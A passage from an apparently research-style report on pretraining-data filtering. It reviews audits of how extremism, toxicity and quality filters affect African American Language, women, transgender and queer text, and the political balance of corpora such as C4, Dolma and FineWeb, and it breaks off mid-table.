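### Why the definition matters

The flagged counts are the clearest evidence that the choice of definition changes the result. Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents under Berger's definition, and only 153 of those under the UK one. Berger counts verbal attacks as hostile action, so ordinary bigotry can qualify without any political programme. This fits the close reading, in which four of the ten Berger texts were hate speech with no extremist narrative and none of the UK texts were.

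Schmid's definition and the UK one gave similar results despite their different wording. After the second check, 135 of the 172 documents in Gemma 4's two selections appeared in both. The close readings can't show which definition is best, because they covered only ten texts per definition, and a difference between five extremist texts and two could easily be luck.

*IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' coded language, defines extremism more narrowly, as ideologies that promote violence against an out-group. A filter that removed only texts that openly promote violence might miss eight of Mattheis's ten extremist texts.

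The audit also tested only the short form of the UK definition. The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) calls its accompanying guidance an essential part of the definition. Officials are supposed to look first for intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. Lawful protest, campaigning and comedy don't count, and "intolerance" means actively repressing people rather than strongly disliking them. A model that classifies one page at a time, without tracking authors, can't detect a pattern over six months. A developer who says a filter follows the government's definition would therefore apply a cruder rule than the government does.

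### The missing jihadist texts

None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives, and only one, a news story, was about jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis tentatively suggest that online platforms may have removed such material before anyone could copy it into a corpus, because regulation and industry agreements rely on lists of banned organisations that are mostly jihadist. They add that the gap may instead reflect which sites the corpus drew on.

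Some evidence supports their explanation. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a shared database of digital fingerprints that helps platforms recognise known terrorist files. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) says that the database originally covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL. As late as 2021, the manifestos of far-right attackers didn't qualify, according to GIFCT's *Taxonomy Report 2021*. The rules have since broadened.

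Removal rates show the same pattern. Platforms removed an average of 84% of the Islamist material reported by Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts them to terrorist content, and 61% of the far-right material, according to its *TCAP Transparency Report 2021 2022*. The European Union's rights agency concluded in *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) that moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

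But the fingerprint database can't explain much by itself, because only around 200 of its roughly 408,000 distinct items are texts. A web crawl also includes independent sites that the big platforms don't moderate.

Language is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Dolma's developers kept only pages that a classifier judged to be mainly English, which cut the crawl by 61.7%. That step would have removed propaganda in Arabic. The gap could also be due to chance. If a tenth of the extremist texts in Dolma were jihadist, a random sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time.

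If platform removals do explain the gap, governments and technology companies had partly determined what extremist text was available before any AI developer ran a filter. The corpus would then contain more of the extremism that platforms tolerated than of the kind they removed.

### Web addresses are a poor guide

Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up where the 16 extremist and hateful texts came from to see whether blocking extremist sites would work. Each came from a different domain. Two were white nationalist sites, but the others included a traditionalist Catholic media platform, a newsletter archive, a satirical encyclopedia and an Israeli news site. One text came from an archive of leaked extremist chats that investigative journalists had published to expose them, so blocking that site would also remove the journalists' evidence.

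Most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the whole sample, so Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that address statistics have limited value for screening. That may be too pessimistic, because each sampled document represents about 25,000 in the corpus, and a site that appears once could have thousands of pages there. Sixteen texts from different domains make it unlikely that a handful of sites supply most of the material, but a few hundred sites still could, and a blocklist can easily hold that many addresses.

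The filtering missed at least one obvious target, Kiwi Farms, a forum known for coordinated harassment campaigns. Five documents in the sample came from the forum, which suggests very roughly 100,000 in the full corpus.

### Text about hatred and hateful text

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to separate pages that discuss something harmful from pages that promote it. They sorted pages into three classes. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm, "topical" pages report on it or analyse it, and "toxic" pages endorse it or help people do it. For example, an encyclopedia's history of riots is topical, while a page endorsing terrorism is toxic. The classes cover five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

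Their "ideological harm" is much broader than extremism, including health disinformation and pseudoscience as well as political radicalisation. Their example of a toxic page is a Reddit thread insulting conservatives.

In one audit, researchers used GPT-4o with a long prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered collection of web pages.

| Corpus | All harms: toxic | All harms: topical | Hate and violence: toxic | Hate and violence: topical | Ideological: toxic | Ideological: topical |
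| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Common Crawl, the source of both C4 and FineWeb, has a lower share of hateful and ideologically harmful pages than either. The filters reduced the share of toxic sexual content from 2.2% to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb. They also discarded shopping sites and similar pages, which left proportionally more news, law and social commentary, and hateful prose apparently survived along with it. These are shares of the pages that remain, so a higher share doesn't mean that filtering added hateful pages.

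The rates depend heavily on who or what measures them. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors on a sample of Common Crawl. The detectors flagged between 4.0% and 6.4% of websites, at least 20 times the rate from GPT-4o. Many of the sites flagged by one detector were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports an even wider gap for C4, where a word list marked 0.01% of documents as toxic and a classifier marked 5.75%. C4's developers had already filtered it with a word list, and the classifier counted a whole document as toxic if it contained a single toxic sentence.

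Mendu and colleagues checked their prompt against 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For toxic pages overall, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 (the share of flagged pages that were toxic) and a recall of 0.79 (the share of toxic pages that were flagged). Perspective API, given the same pages in short pieces, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. The prompt worked badly with other models. Its recall fell to 0.23 with Google's Gemma 2, so publishing a filter's instructions isn't enough for others to reproduce its results.

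GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier called HarmFormer. It processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels the page for each of the five harms. Its overall precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81 are high in large part because pornography is easy to recognise.

| HarmFormer, toxic pages | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
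| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |

For hate and violence, HarmFormer misses more than half the toxic pages, and about four in ten of its flags are wrong. Most of its false positives are pages that merely report a hateful or violent incident. The GPT-4o prompt also wrongly flags such pages. That prompt produced the labels for HarmFormer's test, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

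The scores would probably be worse on a real corpus, because the researchers removed many of the safe pages from the test data. Suppose safe pages were ten times as common in a real corpus, and all of HarmFormer's false positives for hate came from them. For every 59 correct flags, there would then be 410 wrong ones instead of 41, and precision would fall from 59% to about 13%. Most of the false positives are actually news reports rather than safe pages, so precision should fall less than that.

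### What it would take to remove the rest

The audit's estimate can be used to work out what a filter would have to achieve. This illustrative example takes only the 1 in 2,000 figure from a measurement and assumes that every document behind it is extremist.

A corpus of 5 billion documents would have 2.5 million extremist ones. A filter that catches 90% of these removes 2.25 million and leaves 250,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it removes about 50 million acceptable documents, 22 for each extremist one. In general,

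precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of documents that are extremist, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of acceptable documents that the filter wrongly flags. Because *p* is so small, nearly everything depends on *f*.

| Acceptable documents wrongly flagged | Number removed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 50 million | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 million | 31% |
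| 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 million | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 250,000 | 90% |

For nine out of ten removals to be correct, the filter could make only one mistake in every 20,000 acceptable documents.

Current language models already have a much lower error rate than the one in the first row. About 100 of the 217 documents that Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini agreed on were probably neither extremist nor hateful, which is an error rate of about 1 in 2,000. Running two language models over 5 billion documents would be expensive, but a developer could run a small classifier first and have a language model recheck only the 52 million documents the classifier flagged. If the language model cleared 99% of the acceptable documents and left all the extremist ones flagged, precision would rise to about 82%.

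That calculation assumes the second model is as accurate on the documents the first misclassified as it is on others. HarmFormer and GPT-4o both make mistakes on news reports about hatred, so a second check may not correct those errors.

A filter's mistakes cluster in particular kinds of writing, so wrongly removing 50 million documents from 5 billion matters more than losing a random 1% of the corpus, which would have little effect. FineWeb has about 12 pages that discuss hatred and violence for every page that promotes them. A filter that wrongly removed one in ten of the pages that discuss them would discard more reporting and history than the corpus contains hateful text.

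## Corpus audits: whose writing the filters remove

Since 2021, several research teams have checked whose writing the filters remove. A filter can remove what members of a group write, what other people write about the group, or abuse aimed at the group. Suppose it deletes a Black teenager's post, a report on a civil rights march and a racist rant. A count of deleted text connected with Black Americans would include all three, but the filter's designers wanted to remove only the rant. Most audits count words, dialects or names, so they often can't separate these three kinds of text.

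### Pages with one listed word

The earliest of these audits examined C4, the 2019 corpus whose makers dropped every document containing a word from a public list of obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version cleaned the same way but without the word list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%, but 21% of the text, because the deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

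They then sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

To see which groups the list affected, they searched for 22 identity terms and calculated for each one

PMI = log [ *P*(mention and removal) / (*P*(mention) × *P*(removal)) ]

The association between an identity and removal is zero if the list removes documents that mention the identity as often as documents in general, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, above words for race and ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 deleted documents. Among them, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most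 of the pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the list is meant to remove, but a substantial minority were not.

In the best-known result, the word list removed 42% of the documents classified as African American Language (AAL) and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. A program trained on 60 million tweets, and on census data about where they came from, estimated the dialect of each document.

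That program is unreliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAL with some linguistics training to read C4 documents that the program had labelled as AAL. They saw features of AAL in 45% of the documents that the program gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 of being AAL, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore describes a mixture of AAL, song lyrics and spam.

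It is a fairly reliable measure of that mixture. Deas and colleagues found 447,032 such documents in the version of C4 made without the word list and 280,604 in the version made with it, 37% fewer.

The list also isn't the main reason AAL is so rare in C4. AAL documents make up 0.07% of the corpus, and would make up only 0.11% without the list. Other cleaning steps had already cut 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million, and a language detector had removed pages it scored as less than 99% likely to be English. Dodge and colleagues didn't measure how those steps affected each dialect.

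Engineers at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had compiled the word list to keep obscenities out of search suggestions. One of C4's creators told Orr in an interview, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, that nobody on the nine-person Google team felt able to define harmful web content, and that Google would not have let them publish their own list. The creator said they borrowed one partly so that its compilers would be responsible for the judgement. The creator called it "the best bad option" and said the team had somewhat expected it to remove text by and about marginalised people, though they hadn't intended this.

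### What a quality score rewards

Quality classifiers can remove far more text than a word list. Two audits from before 2025 tested the kind of classifier used for GPT-3 and its contemporaries. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description, training it to tell Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages apart from a random sample of Common Crawl. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, which they chose because they could match each school to data on the surrounding area.

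Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. With other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by 1 percentage point for each doubling of local home values, and by 0.59 points for every extra 10 percentage points of adults with degrees. It fell by 0.69 points for every extra 10 percentage points of rural population. Take two hypothetical schools. One is in a city where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The other is in an entirely rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The predicted gap is

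3 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.59 + 10 × 0.69 ≈ 12 points

These factors, together with the school's size and type, explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison between schools didn't control for subject, so some of the gap may come from what students in different places write about.

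The scores didn't correspond to other measures of good writing either. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' grades correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (0.12), and the essay question mattered much more. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

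School newspapers are an unusual sample. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covered much more of the web, using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. The researchers used that page to identify the owner's interests, occupation and country, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. In one simulation they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and in another they kept only the highest-scoring 10%. If scores were unrelated to occupation, each occupation would lose about 10% of its pages in the first simulation and keep about 10% in the second.

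| Reference text for the classifier | Pages lost in the first simulation | Pages kept in the second simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit links | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
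| Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

Home inspectors' pages score low across the classifiers, perhaps because many are advertisements. A classifier trained on Reddit links gives high scores to pages by people in jobs that Reddit's users talk about, and one trained on Wikipedia gives high scores to pages by people in the arts. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations score slightly lower on average.

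Contrary to some expectations, the filters generally scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and a country's economic output. Region mattered more for the language detectors, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some detectors misclassified foreign place names and product names as another language, and many Asian pages did mix English with a second language. Asian pages still got lower scores when the researchers controlled for topic and length.

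The study tested each filter alone, while real pipelines combine several. It also left out race and gender, because people rarely state them on such pages.

### Sixteen filters and African American Language

More recent filters give a similar result for dialect, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection. They compared pages labelled as African American Language (AAL) with those labelled as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and common in news and textbooks. The filters included language detectors, Dolma's toxicity classifier, many quality classifiers, and language models that rate text. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL pages lower average scores.

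Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as their example of good text. This is surprising, because Wikipedia's prose is formal. A possible explanation is that many pages labelled as AAL are about musicians. In the audit by Lucy and colleagues, a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave unusually high scores to websites about music.

This test has two weaknesses. It used pages that the dialect program labelled as AAL with a probability of at least 0.8, but the researchers' own readers had found features of AAL in fewer than a third of the C4 documents in that range. The pages labelled as AAL were also about a third shorter on average, and several quality classifiers give shorter pages lower scores. The result therefore shows how filters treat pages that a program trained on tweets labels as AAL, but not how much lower they would score the same message written in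 AAL.

A second test used more reliable examples of AAL: transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts the highest scores, so everyday speech fared better than lyrics, which contain more slang and swearing. But the test included no transcripts of White speakers, so we can't tell whether those would have scored higher. Transcripts of AAL conversations are also rare online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the amount of AAL in a corpus depends more on the choice of sources than on filtering.

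Researchers found little African American Language (AAL) in any of the 12 corpora they examined. The share of documents labelled as AAL was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, 0.12% in Dolma and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

The AAL text that remains after filtering is often a poor sample of how AAL speakers write. In C4, the readers thought 51% of the texts with AAL features probably weren't written by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to be written by a person at all. Some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. About 12% of the documents labelled as AAL shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The readers also judged 29% of the texts inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24% likely to reinforce stereotypes. They hardly agreed with one another on these two questions, so the figures reflect personal reactions.

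The word list made inappropriate and stereotyped texts less common in C4, but it missed swear words partly covered with asterisks. It also removed many sentences that omit "is", such as "he running". These were the most frequent feature of African American Language (AAL) before filtering and much less common afterwards. A model trained on C4 therefore gets fewer examples of AAL's ordinary grammar, and some of the AAL it learns from comes from advertisements and lyrics.

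### How a rating becomes a deletion

Toxicity classifiers can acquire a bias against a dialect without anyone intending it. It begins with the people who label the training examples. Suppose that raters unfamiliar with AAL mark 30% of harmless comments containing the word "gon" (going to) as toxic, but only 5% of other harmless comments. These numbers are invented. A simple classifier trained on those labels learns a constant of

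ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94

and gives "gon" a weight equal to the difference in log-odds:

ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 2.10

A harmless sentence with "gon" then has a sum of −0.84 and a score of 0.30. This is below the 0.4 threshold that Dolma's developers used, so the filter keeps the sentence. If the classifier has learned the same weight for a second dialect word, a sentence with both has a sum of 1.26 and a score of 0.78, and the filter deletes it. The raters mislabeled such sentences only occasionally, but the threshold turns those errors into a rule that applies to billions of documents.

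Maarten Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Raters were less likely to call tweets in African American Language offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. Gururangan and colleagues cite later work in which Perspective API's scores matched the attitudes of conservative white women among the raters, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

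A filter can react to one dialect in particular rather than to unfamiliar text of any kind, though the evidence comes from filters that screen users' requests to image generators, not training data. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote requests in different dialects of English, and separately added typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount. The errors barely changed the filters' verdicts, while dialect grammar changed them substantially. Indian English had very little effect, so the filters weren't reacting to non-standard English in general.

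Reclaimed words are slurs that the people they once targeted now use among themselves, often with affection. The same word can be abusive or friendly depending on who writes it, and a web page often doesn't identify its author. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang and asked 33 volunteers to check some of them. The volunteers mostly agreed with the lead researcher about whether a sentence was harmful (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less about whether its author belonged to the group (0.22), which a filter would also have difficulty judging. Hate-speech detectors also scored slang from African-American and Latin American communities as more toxic than other queer slang.

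### Mentions of women and transgender people

Other audits measure how filters treat text about a group, whoever wrote it. Besides surveying technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025, revised 2026) tested seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl. They identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples and used public databases to look up each person's gender and origin. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. Its "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

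| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, used on the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
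| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text consistently make women less visible. The table mostly supports this, although Perspective API treated the groups almost equally and HateBase removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. The effect on the whole corpus is small. C4's word list lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, by these figures. The quality classifier trained on Reddit links instead raised it from 21.5% to 24.7%.

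Part of the gap comes from pornography. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common occupations in the unfiltered text. For men, the occupations removed most often were much the same as those mentioned most often. A developer may want to remove pornography, so a higher removal rate for women isn't in itself evidence of a mistake. Other deletions are harder to defend, such as those triggered by the phrase "married to", one of the five most frequent matches for HateBase.

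The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at sentences that mention a gender identity or a region of origin. It started from 72,659 sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that set and 48.5% of those about people who aren't transgender. HateBase had flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, because it contains few words connected with transgender people. Since the set includes only flagged sentences, these percentages show how often each filter was responsible for a flag, but not how likely a sentence about a transgender person was to be flagged.

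Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters had flagged, including a review that described a young lesbian character and a Black drag queen. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, and these are likely to be the doubtful cases, so 88.5% isn't the filters' overall error rate. Two students are also a very small panel.

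Filters remove harmless mentions of a group but can leave abuse of it in place. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the quality classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The one trained on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones, which increased the share of harmful text by about a quarter. The toxicity classifiers also differed in what they flagged, with Profanity-check flagging only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did.

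### What this does to a model

If developers remove a group's writing, a model might understand that group less well or treat its members worse. Dodge and colleagues said the word list directly causes models to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train any models to test this.

There is good evidence that models treat dialects unequally. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American Language (AAL) and in standard English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer. The models associated AAL with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict AAL speakers or sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' answers were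 much more favourable.

That study compared finished models but didn't vary how their training data was filtered, so it can't show that filtering caused the prejudice. The models could have learned the prejudice from hostile remarks about AAL, from the parodies and advertisements that remain in corpora, or from the dialect's absence in respected kinds of writing. Larger models in the study predicted AAL text better but were no less prejudiced. Training on more AAL text might therefore improve models' understanding of the dialect without reducing their prejudice against its speakers.

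Veloso and colleagues got somewhat closer to the effect of training data. They took a series of billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of text and measured how well each predicted sentences containing queer slang and how it scored on WinoQueer, a test of prejudice against queer people. The models that appeared least prejudiced tended to be worst at predicting the slang. A model that has read little about queer people may have learned few stereotypes about them and little of their language, as we would expect from protection by absence. But the mixtures differed in many other ways, so the result shows only a correlation.

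They also trained one of the Allen Institute's models further on their collection of harmless slang, and the model's prejudice score improved for every queer community in the test. This supports adding text that members of a group write, but it doesn't show that a filter had caused the original prejudice.

Teams led by Albert Xu and Johannes Welbl provide more direct evidence. They found that models made less toxic became worse at handling dialect. To measure how much harm a particular training filter does, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without, then test both on the dialect and on judgements about its speakers.

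A developer might want a model that understands African American Language (AAL) well but doesn't write in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. They also warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could invade their privacy or spread more caricatures.

### What filter designers can change

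A developer can blame these faults on crude filters rather than on filtering itself, and comparing C4's word list with toxicity classifiers partly supports this. The classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions of any group, while the word list removed up to 4.2%. But some classifiers treated groups less equally than the word list did. The word list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as those of Western men, Dolma's classifier about three times as often, and Profanity-check about four times as often. Only Perspective API, at its high threshold, removed little text and treated the groups almost equally. It also flagged far fewer sentences than the others, so it may have missed more abuse.

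Correcting the labels looks more promising than adjusting the classifier afterwards. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tried several existing methods for removing bias from toxicity classifiers, with limited success. Relabelling the biased training examples worked better, which fits the finding by Sap's team that raters changed their judgements once they knew the dialect. Relabelling takes more work, because people who know the dialect have to check the labels, or someone has to build a reliable way to correct them automatically.

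A developer could take words off the list, which the teams behind C4 chose not to do, or delete a page only if it contains several listed words. Taking words off would keep medical pages and articles about same-sex marriage, but it would also let in more pornography. An exemption for reclaimed slurs is harder to apply because it would have to depend on who is speaking, and the volunteers in the queer slang study often couldn't agree on that.

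Stranisci and Hardmeier credit Dolma's developers with testing their toxicity classifier on different dialects, but found few other attempts to protect the groups that filters affect. The reports they surveyed for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering harmful text, so outsiders can't run a comparable test on any filters used for those models.

Filters could also use a separate threshold for each dialect. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual model, does something similar for languages. It trained a toxicity classifier for each language, removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in that language, and published the classifiers. Because the share removed is fixed, a language doesn't lose more documents if its classifier gives all of them higher scores. But every language loses 5% of its documents, however much abuse they contain.

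The same rule for dialects would stop a filter from removing 42% of one dialect and 6% of another. To apply it, a developer would have to sort web pages by dialect, and the program researchers have used for this labels many pages as AAL when native speakers see none in them. A threshold based on its labels would give extra protection to mislabelled pages, such as lists of rappers' names, but the filter would still apply the ordinary threshold to AAL that the program missed.

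## Corpus audits: the political leaning of training data

Filters that score dialects unequally might also score political opinions unequally. They could change a corpus's politics by shifting the balance between the mainstream left and right, by cutting both fringes, or by removing political text of all kinds. Auditors usually report the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, which shows a shift in balance but can miss the other two effects.

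For example, a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents might contain 94,000 without political content, 3,830 from the mainstream left, 2,120 from the mainstream right, 10 from the far left and 40 from the far right.

| What a filter removes | Left documents per right document | Political share of the corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.78 | 6.0% |
| A quarter of the mainstream right | 2.36 | 5.5% |
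| Both fringes | 1.81 | 6.0% |
| Half of all political text | 1.78 | 3.1% |

Extremist documents are so rare that a filter could remove every one of them and hardly change the ratio.

### Counting left and right

The main audit of this kind is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026). They took random samples from the corpora behind several open models and had language models label each document left, neutral or right. "Neutral" covers both non-political text and political text without a clear lean, but most of it was things like casual conversation, programming exercises and arithmetic problems. Every corpus had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents.

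| Corpus | Used for | Political share | Left documents per right document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma3 | Olmo 3, main part of pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | Olmo 3, later part of pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 4.4% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 5.4% | 2.55 |

The imbalance was larger in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 6.28 to 1 in the example conversations and 4.46 to 1 in the preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. But this kind of data contains little political text. Of the 193,447 documents in Olmo 2's example conversations, only 2,863 leaned left and 242 leaned right.

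Two models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labeled documents in the Olmo 3 corpora. If one model chose "neutral" and the other chose a side, the document was assigned to that side. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used. The prompt defined left- and right-leaning as a clear bias towards US Democratic or Republican viewpoints, and listed typical vocabulary for each. It gave "death tax" as a right-wing term and "estate tax" as a left-wing one, but "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so some documents may have been labeled left-leaning because they used standard terms.

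Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated. Qwen correctly labelled 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones. Of the articles it labelled "left", 86% were left-leaning, and of those it labelled "right", 81% were right-leaning. Gemma's results were similar. The test set had 1.83 left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one, but the models' error rates imply a ratio of only 1.20 from Qwen's labels alone and 1.36 from Gemma's. If the models make the same mistakes on web pages, the real ratio in Dolma3 is higher than 1.77.

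The figures for RefinedWeb and the Pile are less reliable. They almost exactly match those in an earlier version of the study, which used a different labelling model, Llama 3.1. Llama wrongly labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of 2.56. A corpus with no political text could therefore have produced a ratio like the Pile's.

Party names can also bias how language models label political statements. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) found this bias even when the party was near the centre. Human coders in the original experiment showed it only with extreme parties.

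Counting documents by news outlet gives a partial check on the labels. Ceron and colleagues used ratings of articles from 94 popular American outlets to classify 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Documents from left-leaning outlets outnumbered those from right-leaning outlets by 6.1 to 1 in RefinedWeb and 5.5 to 1 in Dolma3. Most of that gap exists because the list has 3.7 left-leaning outlets for each right-leaning one. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one in RefinedWeb, and 1.5 times as many in Dolma3.

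There is fairly good evidence that these corpora lean left by this American measure. It doesn't show that filters caused the lean, because the unfiltered web might lean just as far.

### Dolma3 and Dolmino3

Comparing Dolma3 with the more heavily filtered Dolmino3 could give a rough idea of what filtering does. Political text falls from about 6.0% of documents in Dolma3 to 4.9% in Dolmino3, while the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text hardly changes. By these figures, the left-leaning share of documents falls by about 20% and the right-leaning share by about 15%. If filtering caused the difference, it removed some political text from both sides and slightly more from the left.

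But the two corpora also differ in what their developers added. Dolmino3 is for a later stage of training, for which developers add material such as mathematics problems and question-and-answer text. If six of 100 documents were political, adding 22 mathematics problems would lower the political share from 6.0% to 4.9% without removing anything.

Based on the outlet counts, the sources appear to have changed. Documents from the 74 left-leaning outlets make up 1.09% of Dolma3 but only 0.10% of Dolmino3, and the share from the right-leaning outlets falls from 0.20% to 0.02%. Both shares fell by about 90%, while the political share of the whole corpus fell by less than 20%, so much of the political text in Dolmino3 must come from other sources.

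The corresponding corpora for Olmo 2 show the opposite pattern. Political text rose from 5.8% of documents in the main corpus to 7.0% in the more filtered one, and the ratio rose from 2.75 to 3.12. We can't conclude from these two pairs that heavier filtering reliably reduces political text or shifts its balance in one direction.

A stable ratio can also hide changes in particular debates. Ceron and colleagues had a language model decide whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. They calculated a corpus's stance on each policy as

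stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. The result runs from −1, where every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, where every one supports it. The table gives the stances that follow from their counts for the two Olmo 2 corpora.

| Policy | Main corpus | More filtered corpus | Direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
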